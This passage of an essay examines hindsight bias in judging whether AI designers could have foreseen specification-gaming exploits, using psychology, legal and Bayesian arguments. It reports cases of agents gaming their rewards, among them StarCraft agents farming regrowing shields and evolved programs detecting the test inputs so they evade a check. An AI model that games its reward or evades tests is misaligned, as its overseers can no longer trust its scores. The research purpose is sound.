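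Real designers search selectively, not at random. A good one starts with the parts of the reward function that seem weakest, and has weeks rather than three minutes. But real environments allow far more than 1,000 strategies, and the agent may try a great many of them during training.

Ash and Wiley told their students that every puzzle had a solution, so a student who was stuck knew there was something left to find. But a designer who has checked a reward function and found nothing wrong can't tell whether an exploit remains. Solving rates in such experiments may therefore make exploits look easier to find than they are.

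### Research results

Accounts of specification gaming are often reports of experiments, and Slovic and Fischhoff studied how people judge experimental results once they know them. According to Munnich and colleagues' summary, all participants read the designs of some experiments. One group learned the results, while the other considered them only as possibilities. People who knew a result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment would be more likely to produce it again.

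People who knew that a result was real thought it more likely to happen again than people who didn't know the result and were asked to suppose it did. Seeing a result is a reason to expect it again, but that doesn't justify the difference, because both groups could reason from the same result.

Similarly, a team that has watched an agent find one exploit in a training run may become too sure that the next agent would find it as well. The team might then concentrate on closing that loophole and do too little to look for others.

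Chen and colleagues' replication supports Slovic and Fischhoff's result, but Munnich and colleagues found little sign of the effect in two experiments. They used four real studies, including one on whether changing test answers helps and one on television and language delay. In each experiment, one group didn't know the results, another did, and a third also received an explanation. Among 112 online workers, people who didn't know the results gave the highest surprise ratings for all four studies, but the groups differed significantly on only one. Their estimates of whether the results would replicate didn't differ significantly on any. Among 166 psychology students, those who received explanations were, if anything, slightly more surprised than those who didn't know the results, which conflicts with Wong's finding about explanations.

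These experiments may have understated or missed hindsight bias. Everyone had to explain how each study could have come out differently before giving their ratings, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this reduced the bias. The people who didn't know the results also had to explain why the real result might occur, which could have made it seem more likely to them and narrowed the gap between the groups. With about 55 students in each group, a simple comparison of two groups would detect an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found (*d* = 0.40) only slightly more than half the time.

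### Inventions

Patent law has long required a judgment similar to deciding whether an exploit was predictable. In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Mandel explains in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) that this is hard to judge because neither Congress nor the courts have defined "obvious", and because the judge or juror has to imagine what a skilled person would have thought while already knowing about the invention.

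*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first experimental demonstration of hindsight bias in patent decisions. The bias distorted these decisions more than it distorts other legal judgments, and a jury instruction warning against it did not help. The 271 Patent Blog (2006) describes the materials for a follow-up experiment, which Mandel based on a real patent challenged in court. Mock jurors read about the technical field, the earlier inventions and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. They made their judgments in foresight in some versions of the scenario and in hindsight in others.

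A likely reason for the larger effect is that the description of an invention reveals the idea as well as the outcome. Learning how an invention works can add a possibility that people had not considered, whereas learning that a particular river flooded does not, because everyone knows that rivers flood. An exploit is more like the invention, which suggests that Fischhoff's average figures may be too low for it. The inventor in the scenario was also trying to solve a definite problem, while the designer of a reward function is usually trying to get a robot to walk or a boat to race and has not been asked to look for exploits.

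Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in these cases. According to the 271 Patent Blog, participants in Mandel's 2006 study who judged an invention obvious in hindsight were more confident than those who judged in foresight. Hindsight may similarly produce both a reader's mistaken belief that they would have spotted the lagoon exploit and their certainty about it.

For some years, the main US appeals court for patents held that an invention that was "obvious to try" was not legally obvious unless a skilled person would also have reasonably expected it to succeed. The Supreme Court weakened this rule in 2007, when it held that "obvious to try" could indicate that an invention was obvious. The older distinction is still useful for judging exploits, because it may have been obvious that someone should check the CoastRunners score even if the result of that check was hard to predict.

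### Accidents

A court deciding a negligence case has to judge a precaution by what the defendant knew before the accident. Under a rule that American courts often use, a defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on this rule, designed so that the judgment about the precaution depended on a single probability.

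Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge and could hire someone to operate it through the winter for $100,000 a year. The operator could raise the bridge to prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worth the cost only if the annual chance of such a flood was above 10 percent. One group acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire an operator. The others acted as jurors in a lawsuit, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery.

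Six of the 25 people on the committee (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator, while 29 of the 51 jurors (57 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. About half of the jurors had heard a warning about hindsight, but it made almost no difference to their verdicts.

The two groups' estimates of the chance of a flood differed much less than their verdicts. Committee members who wanted an operator estimated it at about 16 percent on average, and jurors who held the city liable at about 18 percent. Everyone else in both groups averaged about 7 percent. Combining these figures gives overall averages of roughly 9 percent for the committee and 13 percent for the jurors. This four-point difference was enough to more than double the share who found against the city, because the two averages fell on either side of the 10 percent line. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some participants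 may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number to fit it.

The shift from 9 to 13 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The Jury Expert, a publication about litigation, describes a study by Hastie and colleagues with a larger gap. People who didn't know about an accident gave it a 34 percent chance on average, while people who did gave it 59 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 2.8. Fischhoff's average of 1.96 lies between the two.

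In the bridge experiment, everyone received a memorandum in which the city's disaster commission listed flooding among the hazards of the new bridge and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Three quarters of the committee members still judged a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. They had other evidence to weigh, including records showing that the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years but never the height of the new bridge. A general warning about reward functions, such as the one Amodei co-wrote before the boat race was published, is much less specific than that memorandum. The existence of a warning is therefore weak evidence of how probable the event seemed to people who had read it.

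Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that the committee made the larger mistake because of what they call a foresight bias, a tendency to underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. The jurors' 13 percent could then be closer to the true risk than the committee's 9 percent. It would still be a poor estimate of how the risk looked to reasonable people before the flood, which is the legal standard. Similarly, a critic who gives an exploit a higher probability than the designers did may be right about the agent but wrong about what the designers should have thought.

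Part of the gap may also come from the setting, since trials, unlike planning meetings, invite people to assign blame. People who read about an AI failure are often looking for someone to blame too, so this weakness in the experiment makes it more like judging exploits. A more serious difference between the two is that the committee, like Fischhoff's readers, was told what event might happen, while designers are rarely asked about the specific exploit that later appears.

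### How experts compare

Most of these participants were students or mock jurors, while many of the people who judge exploits are AI researchers. Experts also show hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found it in surgeons reviewing operations and in physicians assessing a diagnosis. The evidence is mixed on whether experts are less biased than other people. Roese and Vohs report that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but that Guilbault and colleagues, with more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation.

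Mandel's 2016 analysis of patent decisions found some tentative support for the idea that technical training slightly reduces hindsight bias, but none for the idea that technically sophisticated decision-makers are better at judging what a person of ordinary skill would find obvious. An AI researcher faces much the same task when asked whether a competent designer would have foreseen an exploit.

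Roese and Vohs suggest that expertise could reduce hindsight bias. Experts may make better forecasts, which leaves less room for the outcome to change their view, and they may remember those forecasts more accurately. Both advantages depend on the expert having made a forecast. A researcher who never thought about the lagoon has no forecast to remember, and may also see why the boat went there more quickly than a student would. Under the sense-making account, this could make the exploit seem more predictable to the researcher than to the student.

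None of the participants in these experiments judged an AI system, so the results apply to specification gaming only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for readers who learn of an exploit and its explanation together, without having tried to find it. It is weaker for researchers who worked on the system, because they may have spent weeks looking for flaws and have their reputations at stake.

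## When it is rational to revise a judgment after the outcome

When people who know an outcome give it a higher probability than people who don't, some of the difference may be reasonable, though psychologists usually treat it as a mistake. Fischhoff raised this possibility when he discussed his first experiment. He imagined a judge who already knew of four wars just like the one between the British and the Gurkas, two of which the Gurkas had won. After learning of another Gurka victory, this judge could properly raise an estimate of 50 percent (three wins in five would suggest 60). The judge might also learn which facts mattered, such as how badly the British suffered from extreme temperatures. Fischhoff doubted that his participants had such good reasons for changing their answers, but he was then relying mainly on historians' remarks about how inevitable the past comes to look. Philosophers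 and legal scholars have since worked out when such a revision is reasonable, and their arguments can be used to calculate how large it should be.

### Outcomes as evidence about evidence

Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that the shift is often perfectly rational. He begins with a definition, because the existing ones vary and many are vague. Suppose that a person, A, has evidence about a hypothesis H but doesn't know whether H is true. ES_A(H) is the degree to which A's evidence supports H, on a scale from 0 to 1. You are judging A's position, and P measures how confident you are in each claim. You have hindsight bias if you are more confident that A's evidence supported H strongly (above some threshold *t*) given that H is true:

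P(ES_A(H) > *t* | H) > P(ES_A(H) > *t*)

Hedden also offers a version that uses expected support, which is the average of the possible degrees of support, weighted by how probable you think each one is:

Σ *n* · P(ES_A(H) = *n* | H) > Σ *n* · P(ES_A(H) = *n*)

His argument works with either version, and neither requires the shift to be an error. In a case of specification gaming, A would be the designer and H would be the claim that the agent will use a particular exploit.

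One of Hedden's two reasons for revising a judgment is that the outcome is evidence about what the person being judged knew. Jurors in a case about a derailment read some documents, but a long-time railroad employee has seen many things that no short briefing could convey. If evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the derailment makes it more likely that the evidence the jurors haven't seen pointed towards a derailment. Designers also know a good deal about their environments that published accounts leave out.

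The other reason applies even if you have all of A's evidence, because you may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of a formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 99.9 percent chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1 percent. If the analyst thinks the two versions are equally likely to be correct and then learns that an exposed person got the cancer, the probability that the first version is correct rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent by Bayes's rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities). The outcome gives the analyst a much better idea of what the original data supported all along.

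In probability theory, learning X should raise your confidence in Y exactly when learning Y should raise your confidence in X. Most philosophers accept that you should become more confident in a claim H if you learn that your evidence supports it more strongly than you had thought. So if you learn that H is true, you should become more confident that your evidence supported it strongly.

Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating claims about what it was rational to expect as hypotheses that an outcome can test. In his example, a basketball fan studies the evidence and expects a star to stay in Cleveland, but the star moves to Miami. If it had been rational to expect him to stay, he would probably have stayed, so his departure is some evidence that it wasn't. Bronfman recognises that it can seem unfair to criticise a prediction using facts nobody could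 have had. It would be unfair to count every failed prediction as a bad one, but a failure is only one piece of evidence, and stronger evidence that the prediction was sensible can outweigh it.

One objection to Hedden's second reason is that a perfectly rational person would already know what the evidence supported and so could learn nothing about that from the outcome. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner could doubt their own perfection. For example, someone who has just completed a correct proof might be told that they had taken a drug that causes 99 percent of people to make subtle logical errors without noticing. He admits that he has no conclusive argument on this point. In *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue that, on standard assumptions, almost all evidence is partly evidence about what one's evidence makes it rational to think.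 The dispute matters little for judging AI designers, since neither they nor their critics are perfect reasoners, and people with real doubts about their own reasoning should respond sensibly to those doubts.

Hedden's defence is only partial. He accepts that people may shift their judgments further than the evidence warrants, or because they want closure or need to protect their self-esteem. He gives no figure for how large a shift is warranted, but a judge who can express their doubts as probabilities can calculate one.

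### How far a judge should move

Suppose a judge studies what the designers knew before a training run and can't decide between two readings of it. On the strong reading, those facts supported a 60 percent chance of a particular exploit. On the weak reading, they supported only 10 percent. The judge is evenly unsure, so the expected support is 35 percent. Then the judge learns that the exploit occurred. The probability of the strong reading becomes

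(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

and the expected support becomes 0.86 × 60 + 0.14 × 10, or about 53 percent. Moving from 35 to 53 is therefore correct, and only a shift beyond that is an error. If the judge ends up at 70 percent, the error is 17 points rather than 35. No outcome could justify a figure above 60, because neither reading gave the exploit more support than that.

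The result depends heavily on how plausible the judge found the strong reading before the outcome. The table repeats the calculation for a judge who gave it only a 5 percent chance, and also shows what each judge should think if the exploit does not occur.

| | Evenly unsure | Strong reading unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reading, before the outcome | 50% | 5% |
| Expected support, before the outcome | 35% | 12.5% |
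| Strong reading, after the exploit occurs | 86% | 24% |
| Expected support, after the exploit occurs | 53% | 22% |
| Expected support, if it does not occur | 25% | 11% |

There is a general formula. If *m* is the expected support before the outcome and *v* is the variance of the judge's estimates (a measure of how spread out they are), then the expected support after the outcome should be

*m* + *v* / *m*

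For the evenly unsure judge, both readings are 25 points from the average, so *v* is 0.25², or 0.0625. Dividing by 0.35 gives a justified shift of about 18 points. The formula assumes that the judge treats the level of support for an exploit as its probability, so that 60 percent support means a 60 percent chance of it happening.

A judge who has no doubt about what the facts supported has a variance of zero and no reason to revise the judgment. *Decomposing Hindsight Bias* (Kelman, Fallas and Folger, 1998) reports an experiment in which participants who could confidently calculate the earlier probability did not raise it when they learned the outcome.

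The formula also makes Fischhoff's first experiment harder to interpret. Readers who weren't told the outcome divided 100 percent among four endings, so they gave each one 25 percent on average. Readers who were told that an ending had happened gave it 10.8 points more. That whole shift would be justified for a typical reader whose doubts about the estimate had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 16 points. That much doubt could be reasonable after reading 150 words about a war in Nepal. Nobody asked the readers how unsure they were, so the average shift can't show by itself that they reasoned badly.

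Most of the reported endings were false, but that doesn't show the readers were unreasonable. They had no reason to disbelieve the endings, and someone can reason well from a false report and still reach a wrong answer. In the experiment where students guessed the answers of others who hadn't learned the ending, Fischhoff gave out the endings at random. The endings therefore carried no information about those answers, and leaning towards them made the guesses less accurate. This is good evidence that people misjudge what others foresaw, but weaker evidence that they were unreasonable, since they didn't know the endings were random.

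A judge who uses the formula can still make two mistakes. The first is to revise only upwards. The evenly unsure judge should lower the estimate from 35 to 25 percent when an exploit does not appear, and across all cases the rises and falls should cancel out. But people who read about specification gaming read mostly about exploits that happened. Each of their upward revisions might be justified, but they would be wrong to conclude from these cases that designers usually have strong evidence of the exploits in their environments.

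The second mistake is to start from the wrong number. The calculation should use the doubts the judge had, or would have had, before learning the outcome. Someone who first hears of an exploit by being told that it occurred never had any. If they try to imagine what they would have thought, knowing the outcome may already have raised their estimate, and applying the formula would then count the outcome twice. Judges who don't know the outcome could provide a less biased starting point.

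### Remembering one's own prediction

The philosopher Kevin Dorst's blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends Hedden's argument to the memory design, in which people try to recall their own earlier predictions. Dorst argues that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure exactly what they thought should shift their recollection toward the outcome. He compares this to estimating someone else's opinion. Suppose you guess that Dorst's brother is 60 percent confident that Dorst likes broccoli. If you then learn that Dorst does like it, you should raise your guess, because his brother quite possibly knew.

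He states the result as a theorem:

E(P(*e*) | *e*) > E(P(*e*)) if and only if Cov[P(*e*), 1_*e*] > 0

Here P(*e*) is the probability you originally gave to the event *e*, E is an expected value, and 1_*e* equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if you expect your probabilities to have been higher for events that happen than for events that don't. The size of the shift is the covariance divided by the probability of *e*, which is *v* / *m* in the example of the two readings.

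A reader who replied to the post objected that a question about an earlier prediction has an exact answer, which is the number the person gave. If they gave it honestly, that was their probability, and they had no truer opinion behind it. Learning the answers to an exam doesn't entitle anyone to say they "really" knew them at the time. The reader added that people who revise their past predictions after learning the outcome will systematically overrate their own accuracy.

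The objection seems right when someone gave a number, but Dorst's argument still holds if they gave none or have forgotten the one they gave. Suppose a researcher remembers writing down either 60 percent or 10 percent for an exploit, can't recall which, and thinks the two equally likely. If such figures have generally been reliable, once the exploit occurs there is an 86 percent chance that the forgotten figure was 60. It is sensible to infer that it was 60, but this isn't a memory, and the inference is wrong if the researcher's notes show a 10.

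Dorst accepts much of this. He agrees that the shift isn't rational for people who are certain what their earlier judgment was, and that his theorem doesn't show that people shift by the right amount. But he also considers hindsight bias so robust that nobody should worry about failed replications. That confidence looks premature, given that the Brazilian study published the year after the debate that prompted his post failed to reproduce one of Fischhoff's experiments.

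### Judging what other people should have known

Kelman and colleagues distinguish three judgments that people often confuse. In primary hindsight bias, someone who knows the outcome gives it a higher prior probability. In secondary bias, they believe they would have given that figure before learning the outcome. In tertiary bias, they think other people, who didn't know the outcome, were unreasonable not to give it. Critics who blame designers for missing an exploit are at risk of tertiary bias.

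Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that it can be rational to revise one's opinion of what other people knew if they were in a position to know and now cannot or will not reveal everything they knew. He illustrates this with two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other contains 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, privately shows Group 1 a ball from it, and puts the ball back. Group 1 and Group 2 then both see a second ball, which is red.

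Before the public draw, Group 2 should think it 50 percent likely that Group 1's private ball was red. Afterwards, Group 2 should be 75 percent confident that the urn is the mostly red one, so the chance that the private ball was red becomes

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Group 1 would have been 75 percent confident that the urn was mostly red after seeing a red ball, and 25 percent confident after seeing a black one. When Group 2 sees a red ball, its estimate of Group 1's earlier confidence should therefore rise by only about 6 points, from 50 percent to about 56, while its own confidence that the urn is mostly red rises by 25 points. At least in this example, an outcome is much better evidence about the world than about what other people thought of it.

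Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* applies similar reasoning to law. American courts often treat an outcome as irrelevant to whether an earlier decision was reasonable. In one case, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and the court held that the jury shouldn't learn that the driver was unarmed. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide what sort of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin largely agrees with the dissenters, arguing that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones do.

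Wittlin imagines 100 good decisions, of which 25 turn out badly, and 100 bad decisions, of which 75 do. Someone who learns only that a decision turned out badly should raise the chance that it was a bad one from 50 to 75 percent. The increase is this large because the two rates are far apart. If only 30 of the bad decisions had turned out badly, the chance would rise to just 55 percent. Nobody knows how often careful and careless designers end up with exploits. If learning algorithms often find weaknesses that even careful designers miss, the rates could be close, and an exploit would be poor evidence of carelessness.

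Wittlin also argues that an outcome counts against someone's probability estimate only if it tends to show that the estimate was wrong, and if being wrong tends to show that the estimate was unreasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain and it stays dry. If current meteorology could not have predicted this, a good forecaster would have been just as wrong as a bad one, so the dry day is no evidence against this forecaster. Similarly, an exploit that depends on an unknown simulator bug is no evidence against the designers' judgment, unless they should have found the bug.

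Outcomes are also irrelevant once the facts are settled and only a judgment of value remains. A father who bets his children's money on black at roulette takes the same known risk whether he wins or loses. Thinking worse of the bet because he lost is outcome bias, which differs from hindsight bias because the judge's estimate of the probability hasn't changed. Outcomes matter less when there is better evidence. A designer's notes from before the training run would usually show more about their reasoning than the exploit does.

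### Whether psychologists already allow for this

Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, defends the psychologists against Hedden. He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that researchers often already recognise them, use them in their explanations, and design and interpret studies with them in mind. He thinks there is ample evidence of real bias and that psychologists do not generally see bias where there is none.

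The history gives Gerken some support. Fischhoff discussed justified revision in his first paper on the subject. Sanchirico credits the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey with recognising in 1988 that someone who doesn't know what a decision-maker believed may reasonably infer it from the outcome. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out in their experiments by giving participants the statistics a doctor had used to choose a treatment.

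But the problem is hard to remove. Sanchirico notes that Baron and Hershey's participants could still have imagined that the doctor knew more about the particular patient. He also argues that jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment might have assumed that the city had learned things from running the bridge that weren't in the recording. If so, part of the jump in verdicts against the city was reasonable. Hedden and Gerken therefore disagree less about the principles than about how much of the measured shift remains once researchers allow for them. A study could help settle this by asking people how unsure they were before they learned the outcome, which would give a value for *v*.

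### What an exploit teaches about its designers

An exploit is evidence about the environment. Anyone who hears about the boat race learns that looping in the lagoon scored higher than racing. The designers had access to the whole game, so their information probably gave them more reason to expect the exploit than an outsider would otherwise have guessed. To that extent, Hedden's argument applies.

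Hedden's measure concerns what evidence supports, whether or not anyone has noticed, so it doesn't show that anyone had drawn the inference in time. One of his examples is a set of premises that entail a conclusion, where the proof would be hard enough to win a Fields Medal. Similarly, the complete code of a simulator, a reward function and a learning algorithm may almost determine which exploit will appear, yet running the training may be the only practical way to find out. In that case, the designers' evidence supported the exploit almost completely by an ideal standard, but that is no reason to criticize them for failing to predict it.

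Hedden argues in a footnote that learning H should also raise your estimate of how confident A was in H, since people's confidence roughly follows their evidence. This assumption is fair for a railroad company that was already arguing over whether its track was safe, but doubtful for a designer who never thought of the exploit. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, explains that the usual rule for revising probabilities doesn't cover possibilities a person had never considered, because the person gave them no probability to revise. He proposes that people first extend their beliefs to include the new possibility and then update in the standard way. A reader who does this for an exploit has to invent a starting probability for it after learning that it happened.

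Hedden's argument therefore supports a claim in only one of the three senses of "predictable", the one about the probability that a competent person would have given, and only under certain conditions. It can't replace a recorded prediction, and it doesn't depend on whether an exploit looks obvious now.

The outcome should change the judge's estimate of what a competent designer would have predicted only if competent designers could have told which reading of the facts was correct. Suppose instead that any competent designer would have been as torn as the judge between the reading that made the exploit 60 percent likely and the one that made it 10 percent likely. Such a designer would have said 35 percent before training. The outcome doesn't change that, even though the judge's revised figure of 53 percent is a better estimate of how strongly the facts supported the exploit.

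The distinction can decide whether designers are blamed. Suppose the review panel with the 15 percent threshold for blame gave the strong reading only a 5 percent chance. When the exploit occurred, its estimate would rise from 12.5 to 22 percent, exceeding the threshold without any arithmetic error. If competent designers would have had the same doubts, they would also have estimated 12.5 percent, and the panel should excuse them.

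## Researchers' accounts of gaming and their readers

Whether competent designers could have expected an exploit depends on what they knew before training, and outsiders learn about that mostly from researchers' later accounts. Like a medical case report of one patient's strange reaction to a drug, such an account shows that an exploit can happen, but not how often it happens or how many other researchers expected it.

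### How the collections were made

Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) merged existing lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and invited readers to add cases through an online form. It covers only behaviours that are "clearly hacks", not solutions that are merely poor. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered stories from a field in which programs copy, mutate and select candidate designs. A fitness function scores each design, serving the same purpose as a reward function. They wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the 32 describe results that exceeded the researchers' hopes or resembled something in nature,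 rather than gaming.

The sequel, published by Dharna and colleagues in August 2026, has 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Sixteen are newly documented, told first-hand by the scientists involved, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The organisers invited submissions of stories in which AI "surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe. They provided a sample anecdote as a guide to length, level of detail and "surprise factor". They also contacted researchers who had already told them such a story, for example over drinks at a conference.

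A typical story is in the collection because somebody was surprised, remembered it and thought it worth telling. The three collections also aren't independent, since Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all helped write the 2026 one. The editors tried to verify their stories, but confirming what a system did is much easier than confirming what its designers had expected it to do.

### Shields that grow back

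Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, introduced a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II for testing teams of learning agents. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only the area around that unit, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible. The default reward gives points for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning.

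Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about agents that fought Protoss, a race in the game whose shields regrow. When the agents could have finished off an enemy, they repeatedly let its shields recover and damaged them again, collecting reward each time.

The 2019 paper contains both facts that make this possible. The description of what agents can observe mentions that Protoss shields can regenerate if no new damage is dealt. The reward for damage comes later, after details of sight range, shooting range and the available actions. The team may have written the paper after seeing the exploit, but they surely knew that shields regrow, since this is a basic feature of the game. Someone who reads Samvelyan's story today sees the two facts side by side, with almost nothing else to consider.

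Even a designer who had put the facts together couldn't have been sure of the result. The cycle had to earn more reward within the time limit than kills and a win would. Several agents, each with a limited view, also had to learn to hold their fire for long enough while the enemy kept attacking, and a designer could reasonably have doubted that they would. The behaviour might even have looked like skill at first, since good players use a technique called kiting, in which units keep their distance from pursuers and shoot at them between retreats.

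The simple explanation given afterwards is that agents were rewarded for damage but not penalized when shields regrew. The table shows the reward an agent gets under three rules for removing 50 shield points from an enemy and letting them grow back, leaving aside kills and other units.

| Reward rule | Shields removed | Shields regrow | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | +50 | 0 | +50 |
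| Size of the change, ignoring its direction | +50 | +50 | +100 |
| Change with its sign kept | +50 | −50 | 0 |

*UneVEn* (2020) describes a benchmark's original reward as the absolute value of the change in enemy health, plus a reward for kills. The absolute value was meant to keep the reward positive when regrowing shields would have made it negative. The designer apparently had regrowing shields in mind, yet wrote a rule that could reward agents for letting shields regrow. *UneVEn* offers this only as a hypothesis about why a signed reward worked better on some maps, so it doesn't show that agents exploited the rule. But it suggests that a designer can have the crucial fact in mind without seeing the exploit.

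### Designers who were already on the alert

The same benchmark produced another exploit. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on it, recalls that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". The game's built-in program then took back control of their units and fought fairly well. The team changed the boundary rules to stop this.

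According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents broke the simulator after the team had patched the shield exploit. If that order is right, researchers who had recently been surprised by their own agents still failed to anticipate the next exploit and took rising rewards as a good sign.

But Foerster places the episode in "the first experiments" without reward shaping, meaning without extra rewards for things like damage. Agents rewarded only for winning gain nothing by letting shields regrow, so these agents probably weren't replacing a trick they had lost. The team might have tried unshaped rewards after fixing the shields, as in the published order, or before. The episode is evidence about forewarned designers only if it came after the fix, so it is weak evidence.

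Lehman and colleagues describe cases where the order is clearer. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted, lifting the lowest block high without jumping. To Krcah's surprise, the scores improved almost tenfold. He was building on work by Karl Sims, whose creatures had learned to fall over and somersault when they were supposed to walk. It isn't clear whether Krcah had heard about that, because many such stories circulated only by word of mouth.

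Charles Ofria had a similar experience with self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to recognise them and stop copying during the test. When Ofria made the inputs random, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

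In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it for ever, because the playing area had no edge. The designers enclosed the area and penalised agents for going outside it, presumably in case they found a way through the new walls. The hiders later pushed ramps through the walls so that the seekers couldn't use them. If the penalty was a precaution, the designers had foreseen that agents might get through the walls, but not that they would push ramps through.

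In all three cases, designers who had just seen an exploit had good reason to expect another but still didn't prevent the next one. The warning may have made them quicker to watch what the system was doing when its score looked too good. These cases can't show how often forewarned designers fail, though, because successful patches are less likely to be reported. In another of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, evolved networks were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous but instead exploited the fact that food and poison always alternated. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

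### Flowers, and a warning from years before

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which useful rewards are rare. To encourage exploration, Whidden had the program store shrunken copies of the screen and give a reward whenever a new screen differed enough from all the stored ones. This worked at first, and the agent quickly left the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new combinations of pixels. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

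Before training, Whidden knew the reward rule and could have known that the town was animated. They then saw that the agent wouldn't leave. Dharna and colleagues explain this more generally as a classic instance of the "noisy TV" problem, citing a 2017 paper. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing unpredictably, like a television showing static.

This is a much closer match than a general warning that reward functions can go wrong. A person who knew about noisy televisions and was about to reward an agent for new pixels would have had good reason to look for moving scenery. But the match makes the exploit look more predictable than it was. The agent got stuck because the animations changed the shrunken screen by more than the threshold, and a higher threshold removed the problem. If Whidden had started with the higher threshold, the warning would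 have applied just as well, but the agent would have walked past the flowers, leaving no exploit to match to the warning.

To know how much the warning was worth as a prediction, one would need to count the projects in which it applied and nothing happened. Nobody writes those up. It also matters how many warnings a person can choose from after the event. Suppose that researchers have published 20 general warnings, and that each has a 10 percent chance of seeming to fit any given exploit. If the fits are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 fits is

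1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Someone searching for an earlier warning would therefore find one for nearly nine exploits in ten, even if no warning had helped anyone predict an exploit. The vaguest warnings fit most often. For example, "You get what you select for", which Lehman and colleagues quote as the first rule of directed evolution in biology, fits almost every exploit in their collection.

### A case without a full explanation

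PAIRED is a training method with three learning systems. One of them, the adversary, creates tasks for the other two, which researchers call the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary earns more reward the further the antagonist outscores the protagonist on the same task:

reward = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The adversary is meant to find tasks that the antagonist can do, which shows they are possible, but that the protagonist hasn't yet learned. The antagonist also trains to widen the gap between them, while the protagonist trains to close it.

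The researchers tried this with simulated robots, letting the adversary change the resistance of a robot's joints while it moved. Training failed, and the adversary seemed to tell the two robots apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making things easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully worked out how, but the robots may have started to move differently, which would have let the adversary infer from a robot's current position which one it was. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that identified it.

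The incentive was clear from the formula before training began. The adversary and the antagonist gained from the same gap, and neither gained from a fair test. In hindsight, it is also easy to see why changing the forces during a run was risky, since a level fixed in advance gives both robots the same conditions. But this does not explain how the incentive to widen the gap led to recognising which robot was which. The failure therefore seems less inevitable than the shield exploit, where every step from the reward rule to the behaviour is explained.

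Under the sense-making account, surprising outcomes produce hindsight bias mainly when people can explain them, so readers should judge the problem in PAIRED less predictable than the one in StarCraft. Nobody seems to have tested this. If readers do judge it less predictable, the reason may only be that PAIRED's designers had less success in explaining their problem. The difference wouldn't show that they had less chance of foreseeing it.

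Retelling can also make an explanation seem more complete than it was. Dharna and colleagues write that the adversary "appeared" to distinguish between the robots and that its method is unknown. But in their heading, the agents "Learned to Collude", and a reader who remembers only the heading will remember a more definite story than the researchers told.

### What collections omit and what stories omit

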